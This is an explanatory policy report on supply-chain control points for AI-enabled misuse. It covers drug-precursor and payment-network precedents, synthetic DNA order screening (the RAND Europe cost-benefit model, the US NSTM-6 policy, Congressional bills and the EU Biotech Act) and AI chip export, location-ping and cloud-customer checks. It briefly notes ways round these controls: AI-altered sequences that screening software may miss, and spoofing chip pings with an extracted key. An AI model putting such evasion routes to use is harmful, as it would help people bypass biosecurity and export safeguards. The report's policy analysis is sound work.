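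Later controls on the same chemicals worked less well. A 1988 law covered bulk powder, so producers switched to tablets. Congress then restricted tablets but exempted blister packs, and many laboratories turned to cold remedies from shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited sales of these medicines and made shops keep them out of customers' reach. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that the state laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But workplace and hospital drug tests showed no significant change in use, apparently because users switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere.

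Having fewer laboratories is a benefit, since they are hazardous and leave toxic waste. But the policy didn't reduce drug use, and people with colds bore much of the burden. Eventually, large Mexican producers took over the market. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites official figures showing that the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%. The number of laboratories would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether the policy was working.

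### Measuring displacement

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls. One of the studies, by Freylejer and Orr, provides a rare estimate of something close to the displacement term in the return formula. It found that limits on cold remedies raised American illicit drug producers' costs by 114–190%, but that imports from Mexico removed 62–83% of the effect on price.

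In the last section's invented customer check, displacement was 40% and the return was about 2. If displacement were 62%, the check would prevent about $38 million of harm a year and still cover its $30 million cost. At 83%, it would prevent only about $17 million and would not cover its cost. Prices aren't the same as successful attempts, and studies disagree even about the effect on prices. Freylejer and Orr found a rise of 30–55%, whereas Dobkin and colleagues found none. Still, a regulator needs a reason to assume that displacement is small.

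Only 14 of the 37 controls worked. The other 23 targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small operations, or failed because suppliers found new sources and routes. The most durable success came from controlling a substitute. The United States had controlled potassium permanganate, which cocaine producers use, since 1989. In the early 2000s, American production and exports of a direct replacement, sodium permanganate, surged. After the government controlled that too in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. Studies that followed the effects for five to eight years found little or no recovery. Some of the fall may have had other causes, though. Giommoni and colleagues judged that unrelated events could well have influenced the results in 7 of the 26 studies.

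Blocked customers may also switch to a different product. In an interview in SUFE's *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (2025), the economist Adam Soliman describes US action against doctors who overprescribed opioids. About 1% of prescribing doctors accounted for nearly half of all doses. Removing one of them cut dispensing in the county by about 10%, with no offsetting rise nearby, whereas action against a pharmacy mostly moved the trade to neighbouring areas. Heroin overdoses rose by 50%, but for each extra heroin death there were two fewer from prescription opioids. So a control can push some people towards a more dangerous product and still save lives overall. Similarly, an AI user refused by a well-guarded model may turn to an open-weight one.

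Displacement can also change who supplies the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear improvement in public health and a growing role for organised crime after the Czech Republic restricted precursors in a market of small producers.

### Five questions for any control point

These cases suggest five questions to ask before giving a firm a duty.

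1. How few firms control the point? Inspectors can watch nine factories more closely than every pharmacy in a country. In the precursor review, 5 of 10 wholesale controls worked, but only 7 of 25 retail ones.
2. How hard is it to go around? The Russian registrar had a large market share and almost no hold over its customers, because a replacement cost a dollar. The useful measure is the time and money that a refused customer would need to find another supplier.
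3. Can anyone tell harmful uses from harmless ones? A brand owner knows which shops it has authorised. A pharmacist can't distinguish a person with a cold from one who is buying for a laboratory, so the states had to limit everybody.
4. Can the firm see the harmful use? After Visa singled out online pharmacies, sellers disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and the share of mislabelled sales rose from about a tenth to nearly half. Some firms prefer not to look. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) warns of gatekeepers who defeat a duty with a "head-in-the-sand" approach. That is easiest when the duty starts only once the firm knows of wrongdoing, so it is safer to require specified checks on every customer.
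5. Does the firm already have a reason to act? If it has a strong one, a duty adds paperwork and little protection. If it profits from looking away, a duty can achieve more but needs enforcement. Payment firms that served risky merchants could charge 10% or more of each sale, when an ordinary shop might pay under 2%, and it took the threat of fines to outweigh that income.

The answers are inputs to the return formula. A point that few firms control is easier to cover fully, one that is hard to bypass has low displacement, and a firm's existing motives affect compliance. Because the formula multiplies its terms, one very bad answer can make an otherwise excellent point a poor choice.

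### The AI chain

Accidents and misuse need different measures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recommends customer checks against intentional harm, and accountability and failure analysis against unintentional harm. In the table, "going around" a firm matters mainly for misuse. The table's entries are judgements based on what each kind of firm knows and can do.

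| Link | Few firms? | Hard to go around? | Harmful uses distinguishable? | Visible to the firm? | Reason to act already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and makers | Very few | Yes for large training runs, no for running a copied model | Hardly | Buyers and quantities only | Weak: refusal loses a sale |
| Cloud providers | A few large, many small | Partly: customers can switch or buy chips | By size of job, not purpose | Customer and job size, rarely content | Weak |
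| Developers, for models on their own servers | Few | Partly: open-weight models are an alternative | Sometimes | Yes, in requests | Mixed: reputation against competition |
| Developers, when releasing weights | Few | Yes before release, no afterwards | Only by testing the model as a whole | Not after release | Weak: others bear most of the harm |
| Businesses that deploy agents | Very many, but few run critical services | Rarely matters for accidents | Often: risky permissions are easy to list | Yes, if they keep logs | Strong for their own losses only |
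| DNA suppliers | Fairly few | Only if most suppliers check | Often, for known dangerous sequences | Yes, sequence and address | Some |
| Defenders of likely targets | Very many | Yes, for attacks on that target | Often unnecessary | Often late | Strong for their own losses only |

DNA suppliers look like the best candidates for preventing biological misuse, because they can see what is being ordered and refuse to supply it. This fails if a buyer can find a supplier that doesn't check. Thorough enforcement shut down the pirated-software networks, while patchy enforcement left the online pharmacies running, which suggests that pursuing suppliers that don't check would do much good only if it reached all of them.

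Chip makers, like the ephedrine factories, are few and hard to replace. A regulator could use them to learn who holds large amounts of computing power, but shouldn't expect them to judge how anyone plans to use it. Cloud providers know somewhat more about their customers, but those customers can leave more easily.

Frontier developers belong on the list for both accidents and misuse, although with open weights they can act only before release. Far too many businesses deploy agents for a regulator to supervise them all, but a duty could be limited to those that run power grids, water systems and similar services. There are few enough of these to supervise, and they can often prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Defenders are hard to evade because an attack eventually has to get past them, but most lack money more than motivation, so a subsidy probably suits them better than a duty.

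This shortlist still needs testing, and new facts could overturn it. For instance, if customers could easily make long stretches of DNA on their own machines, controlling access through the suppliers would be much less useful.

### Censorship and protected incumbents

A firm that can stop a mass murderer can also stop a dissident or a competitor. Cutting off payments worked against pirated software, but it is also an example of what critics fear, because no legislature had voted for it. Bridy (2015) recounts in *Internet Payment Blockades* that copyright and trademark owners had failed to get legislators or courts to make card networks enforce their rights. The executive branch then secured the networks' cooperation through a voluntary agreement, under which a shop could lose its account after a notice from a rights owner.

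Other groups also tried to use the card networks' power. In May 2020, campaigners asked ten major card companies to stop serving pornography sites (Brown, 2020, *Anti-Porn Groups Target Websites' Ability to Accept Credit Card Payments*). Mastercard tightened its rules for such sites the following year, though that doesn't prove their request was the cause. According to the *Mastercard Impact Report* by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade body, Mastercard could demand login details to inspect paywalled material. Sites also couldn't use content to attract visitors if it was only "potentially illegal" or broke Mastercard's own standards.

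*Revenue Chokepoints* makes the related point that payment firms' freedom to decide what is "inappropriate" can hurt lawful sites, which struggle to replace a provider with such a large market share. This is the most serious part of the objection because it applies to every good control point. Innocent customers whom a firm wrongly refuses can't go around it any more easily than criminals can.

Strict duties can also shut out smaller competitors. Visa's 2011 rules required banks to have $100 million in equity capital before they could sign up new high-risk online merchants, which excluded small banks however careful they were. An AI rule with a high fixed cost would similarly shut out small companies. Cloud companies that also train models would have a motive to be strict with rivals.

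A well-drafted law can reduce these dangers. It can define narrowly what a firm must refuse, for example with a list of pathogens, instead of leaving the firm to decide what is harmful. It can entitle refused customers to a reason and a quick appeal to somebody outside the firm, and require firms to publish how many people they turn away. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that without such limits, using firms as enforcers creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

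None of this stops a later government from lengthening the list of forbidden things, and that risk depends heavily on what the firm has to inspect. Checking DNA orders gives a government little control over what people say or read, whereas a duty to read everyone's requests to an AI model gives it a great deal. This drawback of the duty to read requests, though nobody has estimated it in money, is a reason to prefer the DNA check when the two would prevent similar amounts of harm.

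## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI model can design a genetic sequence or explain a laboratory procedure, but somebody who wants to start an epidemic also needs biological material. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Screening means that these companies check what each customer is ordering, and who the customer is, before they ship it. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) treats this step as a critical point of control because it is where a digital design becomes physical. A supplier can refuse to ship the DNA even if the design has already spread online.

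Concern about misuse of synthetic DNA predates today's AI. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and a few years later private organisations developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). AI has since made the design stage easier. RAND Europe cites a 2025 experiment in which AI models generated entirely new viral genomes that worked in the laboratory.

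Five companies earn 45–50% of the world's gene synthesis revenue, and all five belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders. A global map by IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, lists 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries, but identifies only 69 that screen and 16 that don't. The practices of the rest are largely unknown. A legal duty to screen would therefore change little at the biggest firms, so most of its benefit would have to come from the others.

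### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier first uses software to compare the order with a database of "sequences of concern". These are stretches of genetic code that come from legally controlled organisms or toxins and help an organism cause disease or produce a toxin. Most orders clear this check automatically. Each company in the consortium keeps its own database, so one company may flag an order that another would pass. In August 2025, NIST began monthly tests of how well the software works. Suppliers label 1,000 sequences as "flag" or "no flag". They should flag 200 and pass another 200, and NIST doesn't grade the remaining 600.

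In the customer check, the supplier assesses whether the buyer should have the material. It verifies the customer's identity and employer, searches lists of restricted parties, and considers whether the customer has a plausible scientific purpose, suitable facilities and any approvals the work requires. Under the 2024 US framework, suppliers were expected to do this check when an order contained a sequence of concern, according to a guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

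An employee then reviews the flagged order, because software can recognise a dangerous sequence but can't easily determine whether a vaccine laboratory has a good reason to want it. RAND Europe assumes that each review costs €100 and that suppliers under a legal duty would flag 0.5–4% of orders, which averages €0.50 to €4 per order across all orders. The real cost may be much lower, since some companies told RAND Europe that they pay about $20 per check. AI can reduce it further. In a 2026 study, AI assistance cut the cost of a customer check from $14.04 to $1.18.

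After the review, the supplier releases the order, asks for more information or refuses it. A refused customer can try another supplier, so reporting the order to the authorities may matter more than refusing it. Suppliers interviewed by RAND Europe had contacts for reporting in Britain and the United States but knew of none in the EU, and they didn't know what happened after a report.

### How RAND Europe modelled the effects

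RAND Europe compares three ways to increase screening in the EU. The lightest is voluntary guidance. A funding condition would require researchers with EU grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. A law would cover all suppliers and professional users. For each policy, the study estimates ten years of costs and benefits relative to current practice, discounting future amounts by 4% a year.

The model has more than 200 inputs, from the wages of screening staff to the probability of a pandemic. Most are uncertain, so RAND Europe gives each a range of possible values. The model draws one value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this 1,000 times. RAND Europe reports the average result and the range that contains the middle 90% of results. Repeating all 1,000 runs with different random numbers changed individual estimates by only about 5–10%.

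Most of the expected harm comes from a human-caused pandemic on the scale of Covid-19. The study puts the chance of one at 1% in 2027, slightly below the 1.5% a year that experts gave in a forecasting exercise, and assumes that it would cost the EU €12–28 trillion. The expected loss is therefore about €200 billion a year. Only a small part of that loss involves DNA from EU orders, so even mandatory screening would prevent only about 1.5% of it. Because the assumed loss is so large, this would still be a benefit of €2.9 billion in 2027.

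The study attributes roughly half of the risk to laboratory accidents, including mistaken orders generated by an AI system, and half to attacks. About half of the accident risk comes from laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens. Screening wouldn't reduce that part, because suppliers would still serve those laboratories, but it would prevent almost all accidents in laboratories without approval.

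The model has two kinds of attackers. Naive attackers don't know about screening and order from any company, so their chance of failure rises directly with the share of companies that screen. Strategic attackers make several attempts to get around the rules. Each attempt has some chance of success and a small chance of ruining the attack through extra cost or inferior material. They give up when they run out of attempts they can safely make. RAND Europe treats displacement cautiously, since it doesn't assume that closing one source closes them all.

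Legitimate research suffers because suppliers wrongly refuse some orders, some researchers avoid work that might cause them legal trouble, and others can afford fewer projects at higher prices. Suppliers currently reject fewer than 0.001% of orders, but RAND Europe expects legal liability to make them more cautious, so that they wrongly refuse 0.01–0.11% of screened orders after review. A mandatory law would also reduce orders placed in the EU by 0.6%, compared with 0.1% for the funding condition and nothing for voluntary guidance.

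A researcher who loses an order might make the DNA in-house, move the work abroad, find a supplier that breaks the rules or abandon the project. Weighing these outcomes, the study estimates that each lost order costs the EU €1,000 on average, with a range of €100–3,100. This includes part of the wider value of the science, which the study estimates at 50 to 300 times the cost of the research.

### What the model found

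RAND Europe's study estimates net benefits in 2036 of €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for the funding condition and €4.6 billion for a mandatory law. That is the final year of the ten-year period, when the market is largest, and the annual averages over the period are about a quarter lower. The study's summary presents the 2036 figures as the averages, but its detailed tables show that they are for that year alone.

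| Policy | Average yearly benefit | Average yearly cost | Average net benefit (90% range) | Net benefit in 2036 (90% range) | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | €180m | €38m | €140m (−€40m to €720m) | €190m (−€50m to €970m) | 1% |
| Funding condition | €920m | €140m | €780m (−€70m to €3.3bn) | €1.1bn (−€100m to €4.4bn) | 6% |
| Mandatory | €4.1bn | €660m | €3.5bn (−€400m to €14bn) | €4.6bn (−€800m to €18.3bn) | 35% |

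The best-known result is that mandatory screening avoids about €6 of losses for every €1 spent, both on average over the ten years and in 2036. The corresponding figures are about €7 for the funding condition and €5 for voluntary guidance. About 7% of the simulation runs produced a net loss, mostly because they used a low probability of a pandemic.

The funding condition has the highest return, but the extra benefits and costs of each stricter step are a better guide to choosing a policy. On the average figures, moving from voluntary guidance to the funding condition adds about €740 million of benefits for €100 million of costs. Moving to a mandatory law adds another €3.2 billion for €520 million, a return of about 6. The return hardly falls because wider coverage leaves an attacker with fewer places to buy unscreened DNA. In the model, a 10% rise in compliance with the mandatory law increases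 its benefits by about 14%.

Lost research accounts for nearly half the cost of mandatory screening, at €310 million a year. Screening also costs suppliers €270 million, researchers €69 million in compliance, and governments less than €20 million. If suppliers passed on all their costs, ordering DNA would become about 20% more expensive. But DNA is usually less than 1% of a research budget, so total research costs would rise by at most 0.2%.

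Fewer attacks account for €2.3 billion of the average yearly benefit of mandatory screening, and fewer laboratory accidents account for the other €1.8 billion. Without the benefit from fewer accidents, the return falls from about 6 to 3.5, which is still good for a rule aimed at AI-assisted misuse. By the study's 35% figure, the law would fail to prevent about two-thirds of attacks, mostly because attackers can order from suppliers outside the EU.

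The study has some weaknesses as independent evidence. RAND Europe states that the study was commissioned by Sentinel Bio, a charity that campaigns for DNA screening, although RAND says its funders have no influence over its findings. Apart from discussions with European Commission officials, the researchers interviewed only five people (three suppliers, one customer and one screening expert), which is weak evidence of how thousands of scientists would respond.

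RAND Europe also adapted its model from earlier work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for each £1 spent. This is probably the CLTR study. If so, its agreement with RAND Europe is weaker support than agreement between two independent models would be.

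### What would overturn the result

RAND Europe also calculated how far one assumption at a time would have to change before mandatory screening stopped being worthwhile in 2036:

- the yearly chance of a large human-caused pandemic would have to be below 0.06%, instead of about 1%;
- the harm from such a pandemic would have to be below €1 trillion, instead of €12–28 trillion;
- compliance would have to be below 20%;
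- the law would have to stop or drive abroad more than 11% of research, instead of 0.6%.

The study's thresholds for probability and harm look too low given its own tables. Benefits in 2036 are 5.6 times costs and almost proportional to both probability and harm. Benefits should therefore equal costs when either one falls by about 85%, to a yearly chance of roughly 0.15% or a loss of around €3 trillion.

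That still leaves a wide margin, which the estimate needs. Shulman and Thornley put the historical rate of pandemics as bad as Covid-19 at about one a century from all causes, whereas RAND Europe assumes that human-caused ones alone will be at least that frequent. The law would still be worth its costs if RAND Europe's rate were three times too high, but not if it were ten times too high, unless the costs are also lower than RAND Europe assumed. They may well be, because customer checks have become much cheaper.

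### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. It will require organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another grant holder, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved companies, which it calls "Adherent Suppliers". The requirements arrive in stages and take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats.

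An approved supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) through a screener that NIST has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The new policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. NIST will now set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary for research organisations.

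The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, where no outside supplier sees the order. Earlier federal guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes, only recommended that manufacturers build in a sequence check and verify their customers. Under NSTM-6, a machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

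Penalties fall on the organisations that receive federal funding. A violation can end their funding immediately and bar them from federal grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control their own purchasing, so the government does not have to inspect every laboratory.

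Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from any supplier. The text encourages screening of all orders, but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. Large suppliers may screen everybody because that is simpler than running two systems, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This is a serious gap because a would-be attacker is unlikely to use federal money.

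NSTM-6 closely resembles RAND Europe's funding condition. That condition stopped 6% of attacks, compared with 35% under a mandatory law, and delivered less than a quarter of the law's net benefit. The American numbers will differ because federal funding may reach a different share of the market, but the comparison suggests that most of the possible benefit depends on covering private buyers.

Three scientists cautiously welcomed the policy, according to Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected a heavy workload for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted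 that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers may offer to exchange or buy back older machines but don't have to.

The policy is also easy to reverse, because a future president can change it without Congress.

### Bills in Congress and the EU Biotech Act

Pressure for a law covering everyone had been growing before the White House acted. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 letter in which people who build AI systems, life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. AI developers have a direct interest in such a law because screening by DNA suppliers provides protection when a model's restrictions on biological answers fail, and the suppliers bear the cost.

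The main Senate bill is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen orders, whoever funds the purchase. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in favour of the bill, says it would also set up audits and simulated attacks to check that screening works. The bill would also order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers. Because the screening requirement depends on where the customer is, it would apply to foreign companies that sell to the US. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

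The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has support from both parties. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", which is a broader basis than federal research grants. Members introduced it on 31 August, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's bill tracker, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills. Its preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, including their sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years, while NIST tested the screeners. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

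The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of the EU Biotech Act, which would apply directly in every member state. National authorities would inspect companies and impose penalties. RAND Europe assumes that the law would also put duties on professional users, so a researcher who avoided screening by ordering from an unscreened supplier abroad could face penalties. S. 3741 concentrates on sellers. In March 2026 the EU's institutions were still negotiating the act's scope and enforcement.

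Under voluntary screening and funding conditions, a careful supplier bears costs and delays that a careless competitor avoids, and may lose customers as a result. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove that disadvantage within the market it covers, which helps explain why major American suppliers have endorsed legislation. Their support deserves some suspicion, since large firms can absorb fixed costs that hurt small ones, but Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards make it harder for incumbents to shape the rules in their own favour.

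### What screening cannot stop

Even a universal American or European law would not cover suppliers elsewhere. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no legal duty to screen, often because their governments haven't yet considered the question. Wider screening would help everyone, because pandemics cross borders. RAND Europe estimates that the benefit to the EU would rise by about half if an EU law led international suppliers to screen customers outside the EU too, but it treats this as a possible extra and leaves it out of its main forecast.

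Screening also does little to prevent accidents or deliberate harm in laboratories that have good reasons to order hazardous material. A supplier can confirm that a laboratory has approval, but not how its staff will handle the material. Preventing either takes laboratory security and supervision of staff.

AI makes screening harder by producing altered sequences that existing software may not recognise. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently updated screening tools against such sequences. Two performed robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz concludes that the tools work but that new approaches are urgently needed because AI methods will keep changing.

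One such approach is to judge a sequence by what it would do in an organism rather than by how closely it resembles a known threat. Able, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, but say that researchers first need agreed definitions of dangerous functions, better tests and more laboratory data. Google DeepMind has developed another aid, a watermark for AI-designed proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept. A watermark could help a supplier trace a design to a known tool, but only if that tool adds one.

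Sentinel Bio, the charity behind the RAND study, says in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are updated. It adds that new laboratory methods have left one form of screening insufficient as a safeguard on its own. The charity remains optimistic about better screening, and aims for more than 80% of suppliers to check both orders and customers by 2030. But it accepts that screening could become less robust than it had hoped, and says it might then give screening lower priority. It is already starting work on other physical control points, including contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

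A screening law could keep up with advances in AI by requiring suppliers to pass regularly updated tests. If it fixed today's software or list of sequences, it would become less useful as AI improved. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

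## Controls on AI chips and cloud computing

Large training runs depend on thousands of chips, which officials can count and which come from a handful of makers. Chips are also easier to control than model weights, because a server full of chips is heavy and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while weights can be sent across a border in seconds. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology at some stage, so the United States claims authority even over a sale between two foreign companies.

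Three tools use this position. Export licences control who may buy the chips. Location checks show whether the chips stay where the buyer said they would. Customer checks by cloud providers cover companies that rent chips instead of buying them.

### Export licences

The current controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) describes. A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Officials consider the buyer, the destination and the planned use, then approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

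China can still get slightly older chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge these sales case by case. The bureau also makes applicants list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The Chinese importer must check its own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This check is weak because the importer earns money from the customers it is supposed to turn away, and American inspectors can't easily visit it.

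Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would ban these sales for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The controls affect ordinary buyers mostly by delaying their purchases. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes an exemption for buyers with American headquarters or an American parent if the seller reports the sale. A Brazilian company may therefore have to wait for a licence when an American competitor in the same city does not.

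Licensing can also fail because the government applies it inconsistently. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce its predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this left an opening for Chinese companies to buy chips through their offices abroad. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that such sales had needed a licence since November 2023. NTD reports that it's unclear how many chips were exported in the meantime, and the guidance didn't require anyone to stop using them.

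### Checking where a chip is

A licence records where a chip is supposed to go. The Chip Security Act, another bill, would require exporters to use some method of detecting whether the chip has gone elsewhere. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods: inspections, companies' own statements, and "pings", in which the chip signals its location.

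In one form of ping, a trusted server sends the chip a message and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 4 milliseconds must have come from within about 600 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look more distant, but can't speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to answer from another place.

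The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department would choose how to check on the chips and could accept "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to put the chips back before the inspector arrived. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal background, but surprise inspections would clearly be harder to cheat.

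Answering pings should be a small burden for a data centre that is already online. The burden is greater for owners who keep their servers off the internet for security, since they would have to accept inspections or open a connection they don't want.

The Chip Security Act may soon become law. On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the bill contains all three acts. The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. The House could vote within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

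### Checking cloud customers

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). iFlytek, for example, rented Nvidia's restricted A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

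BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In practice, the chip seller questions the data centre, which has to find out who owns its customers and add up the capacity they use. The duty continues after the sale, so a data centre can't buy chips for local customers and later use them for Chinese ones. Linked sites count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large job between buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

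The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H200s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that California uses to define a frontier model. The rule therefore applies to jobs far smaller than a frontier training run.

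Checks at this scale are still cheap compared with the rent. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 760 of them cost about $55,000 a day, so even a $5,000 background check would be less than a tenth of one day's rent. A small customer would mostly just have to say who owns it.

The rule works through exports, so it mainly affects data centres abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled chips, including chips in the United States. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, 2026), but the Senate hasn't. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. Wise (2026) warns in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that providers would need more customer verification and records for individual transactions. A milder bill,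 the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty a year later, and the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. The proposed identity check would have burdened far more harmless customers than a check that starts at hundreds of chips.

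### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rents computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Megaspeed and Nvidia have reportedly made chip deals worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf. Prosecutors say Megaspeed's customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, according to *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China* (Shalev, 2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Says a Chinese CEO Diverted Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the Associated Press, which called this the administration's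 most definitive allegation against Megaspeed so far, though no court has yet tested it.

Congress is investigating too. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and House committees questioned him in private on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China*, 2026). Huang said in a written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. Both accounts can be true, since other firms could have diverted the chips.

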